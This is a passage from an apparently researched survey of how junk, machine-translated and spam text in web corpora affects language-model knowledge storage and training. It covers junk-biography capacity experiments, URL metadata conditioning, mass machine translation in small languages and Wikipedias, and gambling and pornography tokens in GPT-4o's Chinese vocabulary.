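Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store, which held-out loss does not show. They trained models from scratch only on invented facts about invented people, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn. They then added junk biographies to the training data and measured how many fewer useful facts the models stored.

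### Counting facts in bits

Software gave each invented person a name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but the employer determines it. Apart from names, the lists allow 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields, 263 employers and two pronouns, which makes about 212 trillion combinations. That is about 2^47.6, so each biography contains about 47.6 bits of fact, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

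The software then wrote the facts in sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." It had 50 templates for each kind of fact and shuffled the order of the sentences, so even a person with 100 exposures almost never had the same biography twice in the same words. In a variant with only one wording per person, the models stored almost as many bits. However, the same researchers had found in earlier work that models can recite facts learned from a single wording but almost never give them in answer to a question.

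A model's knowledge capacity is the amount of fact it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li expressed it as a capacity ratio:

capacity ratio = bits of fact stored ÷ number of parameters

The number of bits a model has stored is calculated from the probabilities it gives to the correct facts. A model that knows nothing about a person gives the correct combination of facts a probability of one in 212 trillion and has stored nothing. A model that gives it a probability of one in eight has stored 44.6 of the 47.6 bits needed. Learning the names adds about 7.3 bits per person when there are a million people, so a model that has learned a million people perfectly has stored about 55 million bits.

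With 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storing the facts about a million people thus takes roughly 27 million parameters with 1,000 exposures and 55 million with 100. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about most of the facts they could recite about the other half.

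### Varied junk and repetitive junk

Allen-Zhu and Li filled one-eighth of the training text with biographies whose facts the models should learn and the rest with junk biographies. They trained the models eight times as long, so that each useful biography still had 100 exposures. Any loss of capacity therefore came from the junk, not from fewer exposures to the useful biographies.

In one version, the junk was drawn from 100 million people. With 200,000 useful people at 100 exposures each, the training text has 20 million useful biographies and 140 million junk ones, so each junk person appears 1.4 times on average. (The paper gives 0.2, apparently because it leaves out the seven-to-one ratio of junk to useful biographies.) Both rates are too low for the model to learn much about a junk person. In another version, the junk described only 1,000 people, each of whom would appear about 140,000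 times given the same number of junk biographies.

| People in the junk | Exposures of each useful person | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 | 100 | The same |

Without junk, a model with 55 million parameters has enough capacity to store facts about a million people. At a twentieth of that capacity, it would store facts about roughly 50,000. The last figure for varied junk understates the loss because it is relative to capacity after 100 exposures without junk. After 1,000 exposures without junk, capacity is about 2 bits per parameter, so the junk still cuts it by a factor of about 2.6.

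The difference between the two kinds of junk is partly one of size. All the facts about 1,000 people, including their names, come to about 65,000 bits, which would fit in about 32,000 parameters. The facts about 100 million people come to about 4.8 billion bits, which would need 2.4 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the largest models in the main experiments had.

The varied junk probably did its damage by repeatedly disturbing what the models had stored. It cannot simply have used up their capacity, because they hardly learned it. Nothing in the text lets a model predict a stranger's employer, so every new biography produces a large error, and training adjusts the parameters to make that employer more probable for that name. The person probably won't appear again, so the adjustment brings no benefit, but it can damage what the same parameters held about useful people. By contrast,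 a model soon learns the 1,000 repeated people, and their biographies then produce almost no error and almost no adjustment. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this explanation, but it fits calculations by Eichin and colleagues on the Pythia models, in which other training text tended to undo what a model had memorized.

The lack of harm with 1,000 people also fits the finding by Chudnovsky and colleagues that exact copies do the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, and that a tiny pool repeated many times does less harm.

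Both kinds of junk have counterparts on the web. The copies of OSCAR's login notice resemble the 1,000 repeated people, while C4's reverse phone lookup pages, each for a different number, resemble the 100 million people in the other kind of junk. Removing exact duplicates deletes the repeated notices and keeps every phone page. But the experiments suggest that removing pages of one-off details matters more for the number of facts a model can store.

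### A marker at the start of useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography and left the varied junk unmarked. With 100 exposures, capacity was half of what it was without junk, instead of one-twentieth. With 300 exposures, it matched the capacity of models trained without junk at 100 exposures.

The researchers compared the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. Nobody told the models what the token meant. The researchers suggested putting the domain name in front of every training document, so that a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in facts. Using a different token for each piece of junk worked as well, but this would be hard in practice because junk comes from so many sites.

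The models could learn to use the token through ordinary training. Storing a fact about a marked person lowers the error the next time that person appears, which happens dozens of times, whereas storing a fact about an unmarked person almost never helps. For unmarked text, a model does about as well as it can by treating all 300 universities as equally likely, without remembering individuals. Training therefore favors parameters that react strongly to facts after the token and weakly to facts without it. If neither kind of biography has the token, the two have the same form, and a model can distinguish them only by recognizing the name.

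Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a label can change how much a model learns from later text. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that a made-up name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random six-letter strings. The training data also contained questions and answers about the made-up names. Statements that began with one string always agreed with the answers, and those that began with the other never did.

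The researchers then continued training on new statements about new names, again with the two strings but without any questions. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new names better if the statement had begun with the reliable string. The second stage did not reward this difference, so it must have come from what the model learned in the first. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repeats. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

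After the first stage, the gradient of a new statement with the reliable string pointed in a direction more similar to the gradients of the matching questions and answers. This may explain the effect, because a training step on the statement would then also improve the answers. The researchers could not establish why the gradients lined up this way. Another unexplained result is that, on questions that asked directly whom a made-up name stood for, statements with a third string that the model had never seen led to better answers than statements with the reliable one.

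A label of this kind records which text helped to predict other text, and that text may be false. When statements marked with the reliable string were true only 95% of the time, the model learned the false ones better than true statements marked with the unreliable string. If the *Ostley Courier* were usually right, a model could therefore learn its mistaken report of 14 cracked cables better than a less reliable site's correct figure of 4. Sites that copy one another might also look reliable, because each one's text helps to predict the others'. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could give more weight to widespread conspiracy theories in a similar way.

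### How far the result carries to real web pages

The biography experiments differ from web training in ways that probably exaggerate both the harm from junk and the benefit of adding a marker. The facts were random, so a model could not work out any of them from the others, whereas a real person's university makes some employers more likely. The junk had the same form as the useful text, while real spam often looks different from its first line onward. The marker separated the two perfectly, but a real domain can publish an excellent article and a thousand keyword pages, and the address of a reposted article identifies the site that copied it, not the one that wrote it. The junk runs included at most a million people whose facts the model was meant to learn, a number suited to models far smaller than commercial ones.

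The effect may still go in the same direction, and several teams have tested this by putting web addresses in front of real documents. This is called metadata conditioning, where metadata means information about a text that is not part of the text.

### Web addresses in front of documents

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo. During the first 90% of training, every document starts with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% leaves the names out, so that the model also works when a user doesn't supply one. A model trained with names throughout, without this final phase, averaged 50.3% over ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training.

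The final phase raised the average to 56.7%. The MeCo model reached that score after 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion an ordinary model needed. Both had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on DCLM-Baseline. The method also helped on C4 and RefinedWeb, and at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though the team ran each experiment only once.

Replacing each site's name with a random string gave the same 56.7%. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's token, the label only had to show which documents belonged together. Short topic descriptions written by a language model did almost as well, at 56.6%, which suggests that grouping documents by topic also helps. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the model learns to favor useful groups or that it learns a better-organized picture of the text without judging any group's quality, but their results don't show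 which is correct.

The names also changed what the model wrote. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with full web addresses attached to 90% of the documents. They mixed in the other 10% throughout training. The model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training, but the gain depended on the test format. With five worked examples before each question, it averaged 47.8% across nine tests, against 46.7% for ordinary training. With no examples, it averaged 46.9% against 46.7%. The MeCo recipe gave no gain in their setup, possibly because their data, models and test software differed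 from MeCo's.

Experiments on artificial languages suggest why prompt length matters. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues generated sequences from 32 related grammars and trained some models with a label that identified the grammar (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, 2025). They then tested whether each model could correctly complete a sequence from its opening symbols, without a label. After five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. After 25 symbols, the scores were 82% and 83%, and models trained with partial labels reached 88%. A model that often gets the label in training seems to become worse at inferring the source from a few words. A short question to a chatbot, such as when Ostley Bridge will reopen, has no label and little text from which to infer one.

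*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the laboratory behind the 1.5-billion-parameter study, compared more kinds of label in the same setup, using five worked examples per question.

| Text in front of each document | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| Quality score, fine scale | 47.3 |
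| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| The same five meaningless tokens every time | 47.1 |

Finer labels helped more than coarse ones, but combining the address with the fine quality score gave no further gain. The gains do not prove that models learn which sites to favor. Five tokens that are identical for every document, and so contain no information about its source, gave a gain of 0.4 points (last row), compared with 1 point for the full address. The team found that a model's response to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, but says it has no clear explanation of why any of the labels work.

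Unlike the biography experiments, none of these trials counted how many facts a model had stored. The closest test they used was MMLU, where the gains were small. MeCo raised the MMLU score from 36.1% to 36.3%, and full web addresses raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 31.8% to 32.8%. No trial on web text has yet shown an equivalent of the twentyfold loss and near-recovery seen with the invented biographies.

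Labels may be more useful when the correct answer depends on the source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from including the origin of news text in pretraining, for questions whose answers vary by place. The web address probably accounted for most of this benefit, since it can show both the country and the news outlet. Publication dates could similarly help separate old answers from new ones, for example about who is president.

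Some developers already train large models this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes putting labels for text type, language, subject and source in front of each training example. The model was first trained to predict both the labels and the text, and in a later stage only the text.

The largest recent gains come from labels that rate a document's quality rather than identify its source. At NVIDIA, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model grade documents on their writing, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with the overall grade, from low to high, in front of each mathematics and code document. It scored 48.7 on average, versus 43.1 for a model trained without grades. The gain was large on a test of school mathematics problems (50.2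 versus 35.8) but small on MMLU (42.7 versus 40.4). In other runs, which continued training an existing model, using grades achieved the same scores with as little as 1/2.8 of the computation, even counting the computation used for grading.

Only mathematics and code documents had grades, so any grade also marked a document as one of those, much as the special token marked the useful biographies. This may partly explain why the gains were largest in those subjects. Grades also cannot replace a record of a text's source, since the grader judges only the text.

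## Machine-translated pages in many languages

A web address shows which site published a page, but not whether a person wrote it in the language it appears in. Free translation software has been online since 1997, and a site can use it to publish one article in dozens of languages at almost no cost. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) measured how often sentences on the web appear in several languages. They inferred that when a sentence appears in many languages, software produced most of the translations.

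### Grouping sentences across languages

The team, most of whom worked at Amazon, started with ccMatrix, a set of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had extracted from 32 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from February 2020. Those researchers used a program called LASER to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers in any language. They then paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were close. Each pair has a margin score, which is higher if the two sentences are much closer to each other than to the other candidates.

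Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into groups, working from the highest score to the lowest. If the highest-scoring pair links "Ostley Bridge is closed" with its German translation, those two sentences start a group. If a later pair links the English sentence with a Swahili one, the Swahili sentence joins the group. A German–Swahili pair then changes nothing, because both sentences are already in the group. The group now covers three languages, a number the researchers call the multi-way parallelism of its sentences.

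They kept one sentence per language in each group, mainly to drop copies that differed only in punctuation or capital letters. This left 6.38 billion sentences in 2.19 billion groups, across 90 languages.

| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% |

Of the sentences that have a translation, 57.1% belong to groups of three or more languages. In English, 9.4% of the distinct sentences in the snapshots had at least one match in another language, and in French 17.5% did. Both figures include originals as well as translations. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text belonged to groups of 4.0 languages on average, and those in the ten languages with the least text to groups of 8.6.

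### The evidence for machine translation

The researchers scored translation quality with CometQE, a model trained on people's ratings of translations. It predicts the rating from a sentence and its translation, without needing a correct version for comparison. They scored a million random pairs in each of eight directions, such as English to German and Chinese to English.

The average score was 74.5 for sentences found in only two languages, 72.7 for three or four, 70.4 for five to seven and 68.3 for eight or more. Scores fell in all eight directions, by 3.3 to 8.8 points. Widely translated sentences tend to be short, but scores also fell among sentences of the same length.

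Machine translation is the most likely explanation because it adds almost no cost per language, while a publisher who pays translators for eight languages spends a lot and will probably expect good work. Independent support comes from the makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text. They told the team that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of their sentence pairs in small languages covered by popular translation systems.

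Several things weaken the inference, though none seems likely to overturn it. CometQE was trained on texts from an annual translation competition and is less reliable on other material, so some of the fall in scores could come from a change of subject matter. The grouping method may also contribute. In a group of two, LASER matched the sentences directly, but in a group of eight, the French and German sentences may be together only because each matched the English one, and small shifts in meaning could add up. The team did not make a comparison with human translations of the same kind of text, which would show how much these effects matter.

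In a test on competition texts, LASER rated machine translations about 3 percentage points closer to the original than human translations. The software that built ccMatrix may therefore have collected too many machine translations.

The paper's strongest claim is that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in small languages. This claim is also the least directly tested, because the quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers could calculate the share of sentences with a translation for only the 54 largest of the 90 languages. The data also ends before ChatGPT, and translation software has improved since then, so low quality would be a weaker sign of machine translation in a newer crawl.

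### Which text gets translated

Text that appears in many languages differs from other text even before anyone translates it. English sentences found in only one other language averaged 104 characters, compared with 60 for those found in eight or more languages. The widely translated sentences were also easier for a language model to predict. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics, and the table shows six of those topics.

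| Topic | In 2 languages | In 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and opinion | 22.5% | 40.1% |
| News and information | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Business, industry and finance | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Books, arts and entertainment | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Law and government | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Religion | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The researchers searched the web for 100 of the widely translated conversation and opinion sentences. Most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, so the articles were probably written in English and then translated into other languages, most likely to earn advertising money. This check covered one topic in one language, and the pattern may not hold for other topics or languages.

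Mass translation adds about the same amount of text to every language, so it has the greatest effect on languages with the least text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) reports that the Zulu part of FineWeb2 contains 72 million words. If a site translated 10 million words of advice articles into every language, it would publish the equivalent of 14% of that Zulu text, but a negligible fraction of the trillions of words available in English. If Ostley had its own small language, a model's training text in that language could include a great deal about boats and happiness and very little about the bridge.

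### Small Wikipedias

For most languages, the web offers few sources of text other than sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues found that such sites supplied more than half of the documents in 70% of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb2. Human translators produced most Bible text, but anyone can add an article to Wikipedia.

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that people who did not speak Greenlandic had published virtually all the articles in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and that a growing number of them had pasted in machine translations. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the edition and teaches Greenlandic in Denmark, deleted most of the articles and later asked Wikipedia to close the edition. Wikipedia agreed in 2025.

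Errors like these can feed back into the software that made them. Translation programs and chatbots learn a small language from whatever text is available, and Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source. Suppose a program has learned the wrong word for "bridge", and contributors use it to publish 20 articles about bridges. If only five other pages in the language use the right word, the wrong one will appear in 80% of the relevant pages used to train the next program. That program will probably use the wrong word too, and contributors will then paste its output into more articles.

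The reporting describes this loop but does not measure how much worse translations become with each round. The best-documented case of one wrong term entering models, "vegetative electron microscopy", involves scientific papers, not Wikipedia.

Estimates of how much of these editions is machine-translated vary with the method. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, a language spoken in Canada, found machine-translated portions in more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences.

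*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked the revision records of 889 Wikipedia articles in many languages. It flagged an article if someone had created it with Wikipedia's own translation tool, or if accounts with names ending in "bot" had created it or made up most of its recent editors. This rule flagged 13.3% of all the articles and 41.5% (44 of 106) of those in Swahili. Most European editions were at or below 7%. The true share of machine-made articles could be higher or lower, because the rule misses text that contributors pasted in from other translation programs and counts articles that editors drafted with the tool and then corrected.

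Bots also write many Wikipedia articles without translating anything. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned every edition except English, using the kind of cleaning developers apply to web crawls. MinHash, a method for finding near-duplicates, marked 28% of the articles as surplus. For example, the pages about Philippine regions in Pangasinan, a Philippine language, are identical except for the name, population, number of households and area. The edition in Cebuano, another Philippine language, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles, and the Swedish edition lost 47%.

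Removing this text did little harm. For each of 50 languages, the researchers trained one small model on the original edition and another on the cleaned one, then compared their scores at sorting texts by topic. Most scores changed by less than 5 points. Cebuano gained 12, but Acehnese, which had only 13,000 articles before cleaning, lost 12. Models trained on the same number of randomly chosen articles generally did worse than those trained on the cleaned text, which suggests that the cleaning removed the less useful articles.

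These steps catch repeated wording, so they miss a badly translated article that has no near-duplicate. Tatariya and colleagues searched for text in the wrong alphabet and found some articles that contributors had left largely in English, such as the Assamese one on Alexander Fleming. They think detecting other badly translated articles will require people who read the language.

### What corpus builders do about it

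Most pipelines, including the main one behind FineWeb2, have no step aimed at machine translation. Penedo and colleagues set many of the thresholds for FineWeb2's quality filters using statistics from each language's Wikipedia, so in some languages the thresholds may be based on text that contains a lot of machine translation. They also noticed that some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words got onto the lists of common words they compiled for each language.

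HPLT is a European academic project that publishes text in almost 200 languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes its second release, reports that the project removed machine-generated text only to a limited extent because such text is hard to detect.

For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked native or fluent speakers to read random documents in 23 languages. The readers marked a document as unnatural if it contained very obvious machine translation, word lists written for search engines or a lot of boilerplate. The estimated share of unnatural documents was at most 1% in Catalan and between 24% and 30% in Czech. These judgments are subjective, and one Czech reader marked 34% of documents while another marked 1%.

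Thompson and colleagues suggested filtering out sentences that have translations in many languages. This would remove fluent machine translations as well as clumsy ones, but it would also remove originals and good human translations, including most of the Bible text that some corpora depend on.

Detecting machine translation from the text alone remains unreliable. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether three 2025 language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, could tell if a person or a machine had translated a sentence. Without examples in the prompt, the models recognized 68% to 90% of the human translations into English but only 14% to 30% of the machine ones. With examples, they flagged about 46% of low-quality machine translations and 16% of high-quality ones.

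A filter as weak as Gemini would do a small language more harm than good. On conversational Swahili, Gemini correctly identified 77% of human translations but only 46% of machine translations. If half of a corpus were machine-translated, deleting everything Gemini flagged as machine-translated would lower that share only to 41%, and would also delete 23% of the human text.

Smaller models trained for the task did better, especially on passages of up to 300 tokens. On English medical text, one model's accuracy rose from 51% for single sentences to 86% for passages. The trained detectors were consistently worse at catching output from translation systems that were not represented in their training data, and a web corpus contains the output of decades of different systems. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested unfamiliar systems only in English and Spanish, so performance in Swahili and Afrikaans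 could be worse than their results suggest.

### Whether the models suffer

Thompson and colleagues did not train any models. Other researchers have, usually on text they translated themselves, which lets them compare it with native text (text that people wrote in the language).

Kunz trained models with 125 million parameters on text that a Google model had translated into English from 24 languages. This reversed the usual direction of translation, because English has the best tests. Even with a gigabyte of training text, none of these models predicted native English as well as one trained on native pages. On English web pages, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 (lower is better), compared with 21.0 for the best of the others, which was trained on text translated from Swedish. The native and Swedish-trained models scored 75.4% and 74.4% on a test of picking the grammatical sentence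 from a pair.

The translated text was also less varied. A 100-megabyte sample of native English contained 836,000 different words, while samples translated from other languages contained between 351,000 and 611,000. The model trained on native English had an advantage in the web page test because its training text came from the same corpus, but it also did better on textbooks, travel guides and news articles. Translating into English is easier than translating into a small language, so training on translated text may do more harm in small languages.

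A small penalty matters less if the alternative is too little text. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained models on English text translated into Indonesian and Tamil, and continued training some of them on native text. The table shows their largest Indonesian models, which have 774 million parameters. Random guessing would give a score of 50 on the grammar test.

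| Test | 4.3 billion native tokens | 2.9 billion translated tokens | The same, then 1 billion native tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Detecting abusive language | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

The model in the last column was trained on less than a quarter as much native text as the native model, yet matched or beat it on two tests. Even poor translations helped. The system that produced the Tamil text scored 4.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. A model trained on its output and then on 2.5 billion native tokens predicted native Tamil better than one trained on 5 billion native tokens alone. Translated text was least useful for detecting abuse, which depends on knowing what is insulting in Indonesia.

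Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into nine languages and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the translations and the English originals. The model averaged 43.8% on tests of understanding and reasoning in the nine languages, the same as Google's Gemma model, which has twice as many parameters.

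But the model scored only 65% on tests of French grammar and vocabulary, while Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.2 scored 76%. On questions native speakers wrote about everyday life in Indonesia, it scored 49%, no better than guessing. The researchers then trained it on a mixture that included about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text, less than 3% of its total training. Its French score rose to 75% and its Indonesian score to 58%.

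The reasoning scores probably make translated training data look better than it is. Penedo and colleagues note that many non-English tests are themselves machine-translated, and Kunz cites evidence that models find translated tests easier than native ones. The French and Indonesian results are better evidence of what translated text leaves out.

These experiments are also limited evidence about the pages that Thompson and colleagues found. Velasco and Roque took half of their English text, and Wang and colleagues took all of theirs, from FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for their educational value. Mass translation on the web seems to favor cheaply produced advice articles, and it has used whatever software was available at the time. The models in these experiments were also small, and a larger model may treat translations more like repeated copies, as Kazdan and colleagues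 found.

Developers now produce large amounts of translated training text. Oepen and colleagues used translation software to turn selected English pages into about 3.3 trillion tokens in 36 languages and language variants, but they called for more study of the pitfalls before others rely on such text. Their translations come as a separate, labeled collection, so developers can choose how much to use. That is much harder when machine translations are scattered through a web crawl.

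## Spam phrases in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

Anyone can download GPT-4o's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it uses to split up text, although the text OpenAI used to train the model is not public. Software builds the vocabulary by counting repeated strings in a large sample of text, so the entries give clues about what the sample contained. In May 2024, Chinese speakers found that many of the longest Chinese entries came from advertisements for gambling and pornography.

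### How a frequent string becomes one token

OpenAI's vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a method first used for compressing data. The software cuts the text into words and each word into bytes, with one byte for each plain English letter. It then finds the most common pair of neighboring pieces, joins them into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

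Suppose the whole text consists of "bet" six times, "bed" three times and "red" twice.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | How the three words now split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | b·e·t, b·e·d, r·e·d |
| 1 | b + e | 9 | be·t, be·d, r·e·d |
| 2 | be + t | 6 | bet, be·d, r·e·d |
| 3 | be + d | 3 | bet, bed, r·e·d |

If the developers stop after two merges, "bet" is a single token and "red" still takes three. The vocabulary also keeps "be", which the software made first and then used to build "bet". Each new token gets the next number, so a low number usually means the string was common.

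The tokenizer first splits text at spaces, so a token almost never covers more than one English word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the tokenizer treats a run of characters up to the next punctuation mark as one word, and an entire phrase can become a token if enough pages repeat it. People rarely write the same ten characters in a row by chance, so the longest Chinese tokens mostly come from copied text. English spam could be just as common in the sample without producing any noticeable tokens.

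### The 100 longest Chinese tokens

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. The vocabulary was meant to represent text in languages other than English with fewer tokens, which makes the model faster and cheaper to use. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that one Hindi sample shrank from 90 tokens to 31.

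The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens. Only three were phrases people might use in everyday conversation, according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). The rest came from gambling or pornography, and the longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". GPT-4's longest Chinese tokens had been ordinary terms such as "life cycles". Deedy Das, an investor who used to work on Google Search, checked the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary and found names from the news and common English words.

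*OpenAI's Chinese problem*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, took the finding to mean that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. The count does not support this claim, because it covers only the 100 longest tokens and does not measure how much text the phrases took up.

### How many tokens were spam

The fullest count comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, twelve native speakers labeled every Chinese token of more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary and judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be polluted. Some polluted tokens look innocent, such as one that means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app, so the labelers searched Google for phrases they were unsure of.

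| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Odd or meaningless phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 0.8% |

The smaller categories are debatable, since they include phrases such as "watch online". Gambling and adult content alone come to 678 tokens, or 40.9%. The paper's abstract gives "more than 23%", which does not match its own table. The 773 tokens waste little space, since they make up only 0.4% of the vocabulary.

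The team also trained a language model to label the tokens of other vocabularies. It labeled 118 tokens (1.7%) as polluted in the vocabulary of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and 48 (1.0%) in that of Alibaba's Qwen models. It found none in GPT-4's vocabulary, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the source text may have been clean. But GPT-4 also had far fewer long Chinese tokens that could be polluted. Meta seems to have built Llama 3's vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens to GPT-4's, and Llama 3's has only about 100 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4's should have no more than that.

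### Tokens that the model has trouble reading

The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to explain each long Chinese token, and separately to repeat it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the explanations. A repetition counted as correct only if it matched the token exactly.

| Model | Explained, normal tokens | Explained, polluted tokens | Repeated, normal tokens | Repeated, polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
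| GPT-4 Turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo, which splits the same phrases into shorter tokens, also explained the spam phrases less well than the normal ones, by about 14 points. Part of GPT-4o's 44-point gap is therefore probably due to the phrases being obscure. Obscurity cannot explain the failures to repeat them, though, because copying a phrase does not require knowing what it means.

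A more likely cause is that these tokens rarely appeared in the models' training text. A model stores a separate list of numbers for each token and adjusts it mainly when the token appears in training. If a token hardly ever appears, its numbers stay close to their random starting values, and researchers call it under-trained. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that this happens when developers build the vocabulary from one set of text and train the model on another. Developers usually build the vocabulary early and may filter out spam only later. In an earlier case, a Reddit username had become a token, and ChatGPT gave bizarre answers when users typed it.

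Zhang and colleagues have a slightly different explanation. They think the spam stayed in GPT-4o's pretraining text but was missing from the later stages of training, though only OpenAI could confirm this. They note that the model tends to answer one spam token with others, which it could hardly have learned unless the tokens appeared together in its training text. GPT-4o also explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens correctly, so many of them must have been in that text.

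OpenAI has kept the vocabulary for later models, including at least some from 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models share it. The documentation for an independent software library, *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0* (docs.rs), assigns it to the whole GPT-5 series and lists models up to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own library for splitting text still used it as its example in August 2026 (Jain, 2026, *tiktoken 0.14.0*). It is unclear which vocabulary the newer GPT-6 models use. GPT-5 may not make the same mistakes, because OpenAI could have trained it on more text containing these tokens. The Tsinghua-led study did not test it.

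### Estimating frequency from a token's number

Because common strings tend to merge early, a token's number gives a rough idea of how often the string occurred. Zhang and colleagues tried to turn this into a measurement. They built vocabularies from four open corpora, including C4 and the Pile, and counted how often each token occurred. They then fitted a curve of the form

frequency = *A* × *i*^−*b*

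where *i* is the token's number and *A* and *b* are constants that they estimated from the counts. If *b* were 1, a token with twice the number would occur half as often. Real tokens scatter widely around such a curve, so the team fitted one curve through the middle of the data and two more near its upper and lower edges.

They applied this to a Japanese pornographic film performer whose Chinese name is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The calculation has three steps:

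1. The middle curve implies that the name made up about 0.000085% of the Chinese text, measured by length.
2. The team collected Common Crawl pages that contain the name and measured how much of their text it takes up. Their result implies about 0.017%, or one part in 5,900.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.5%, the estimated share of the Chinese training text that came from pages naming the performer.

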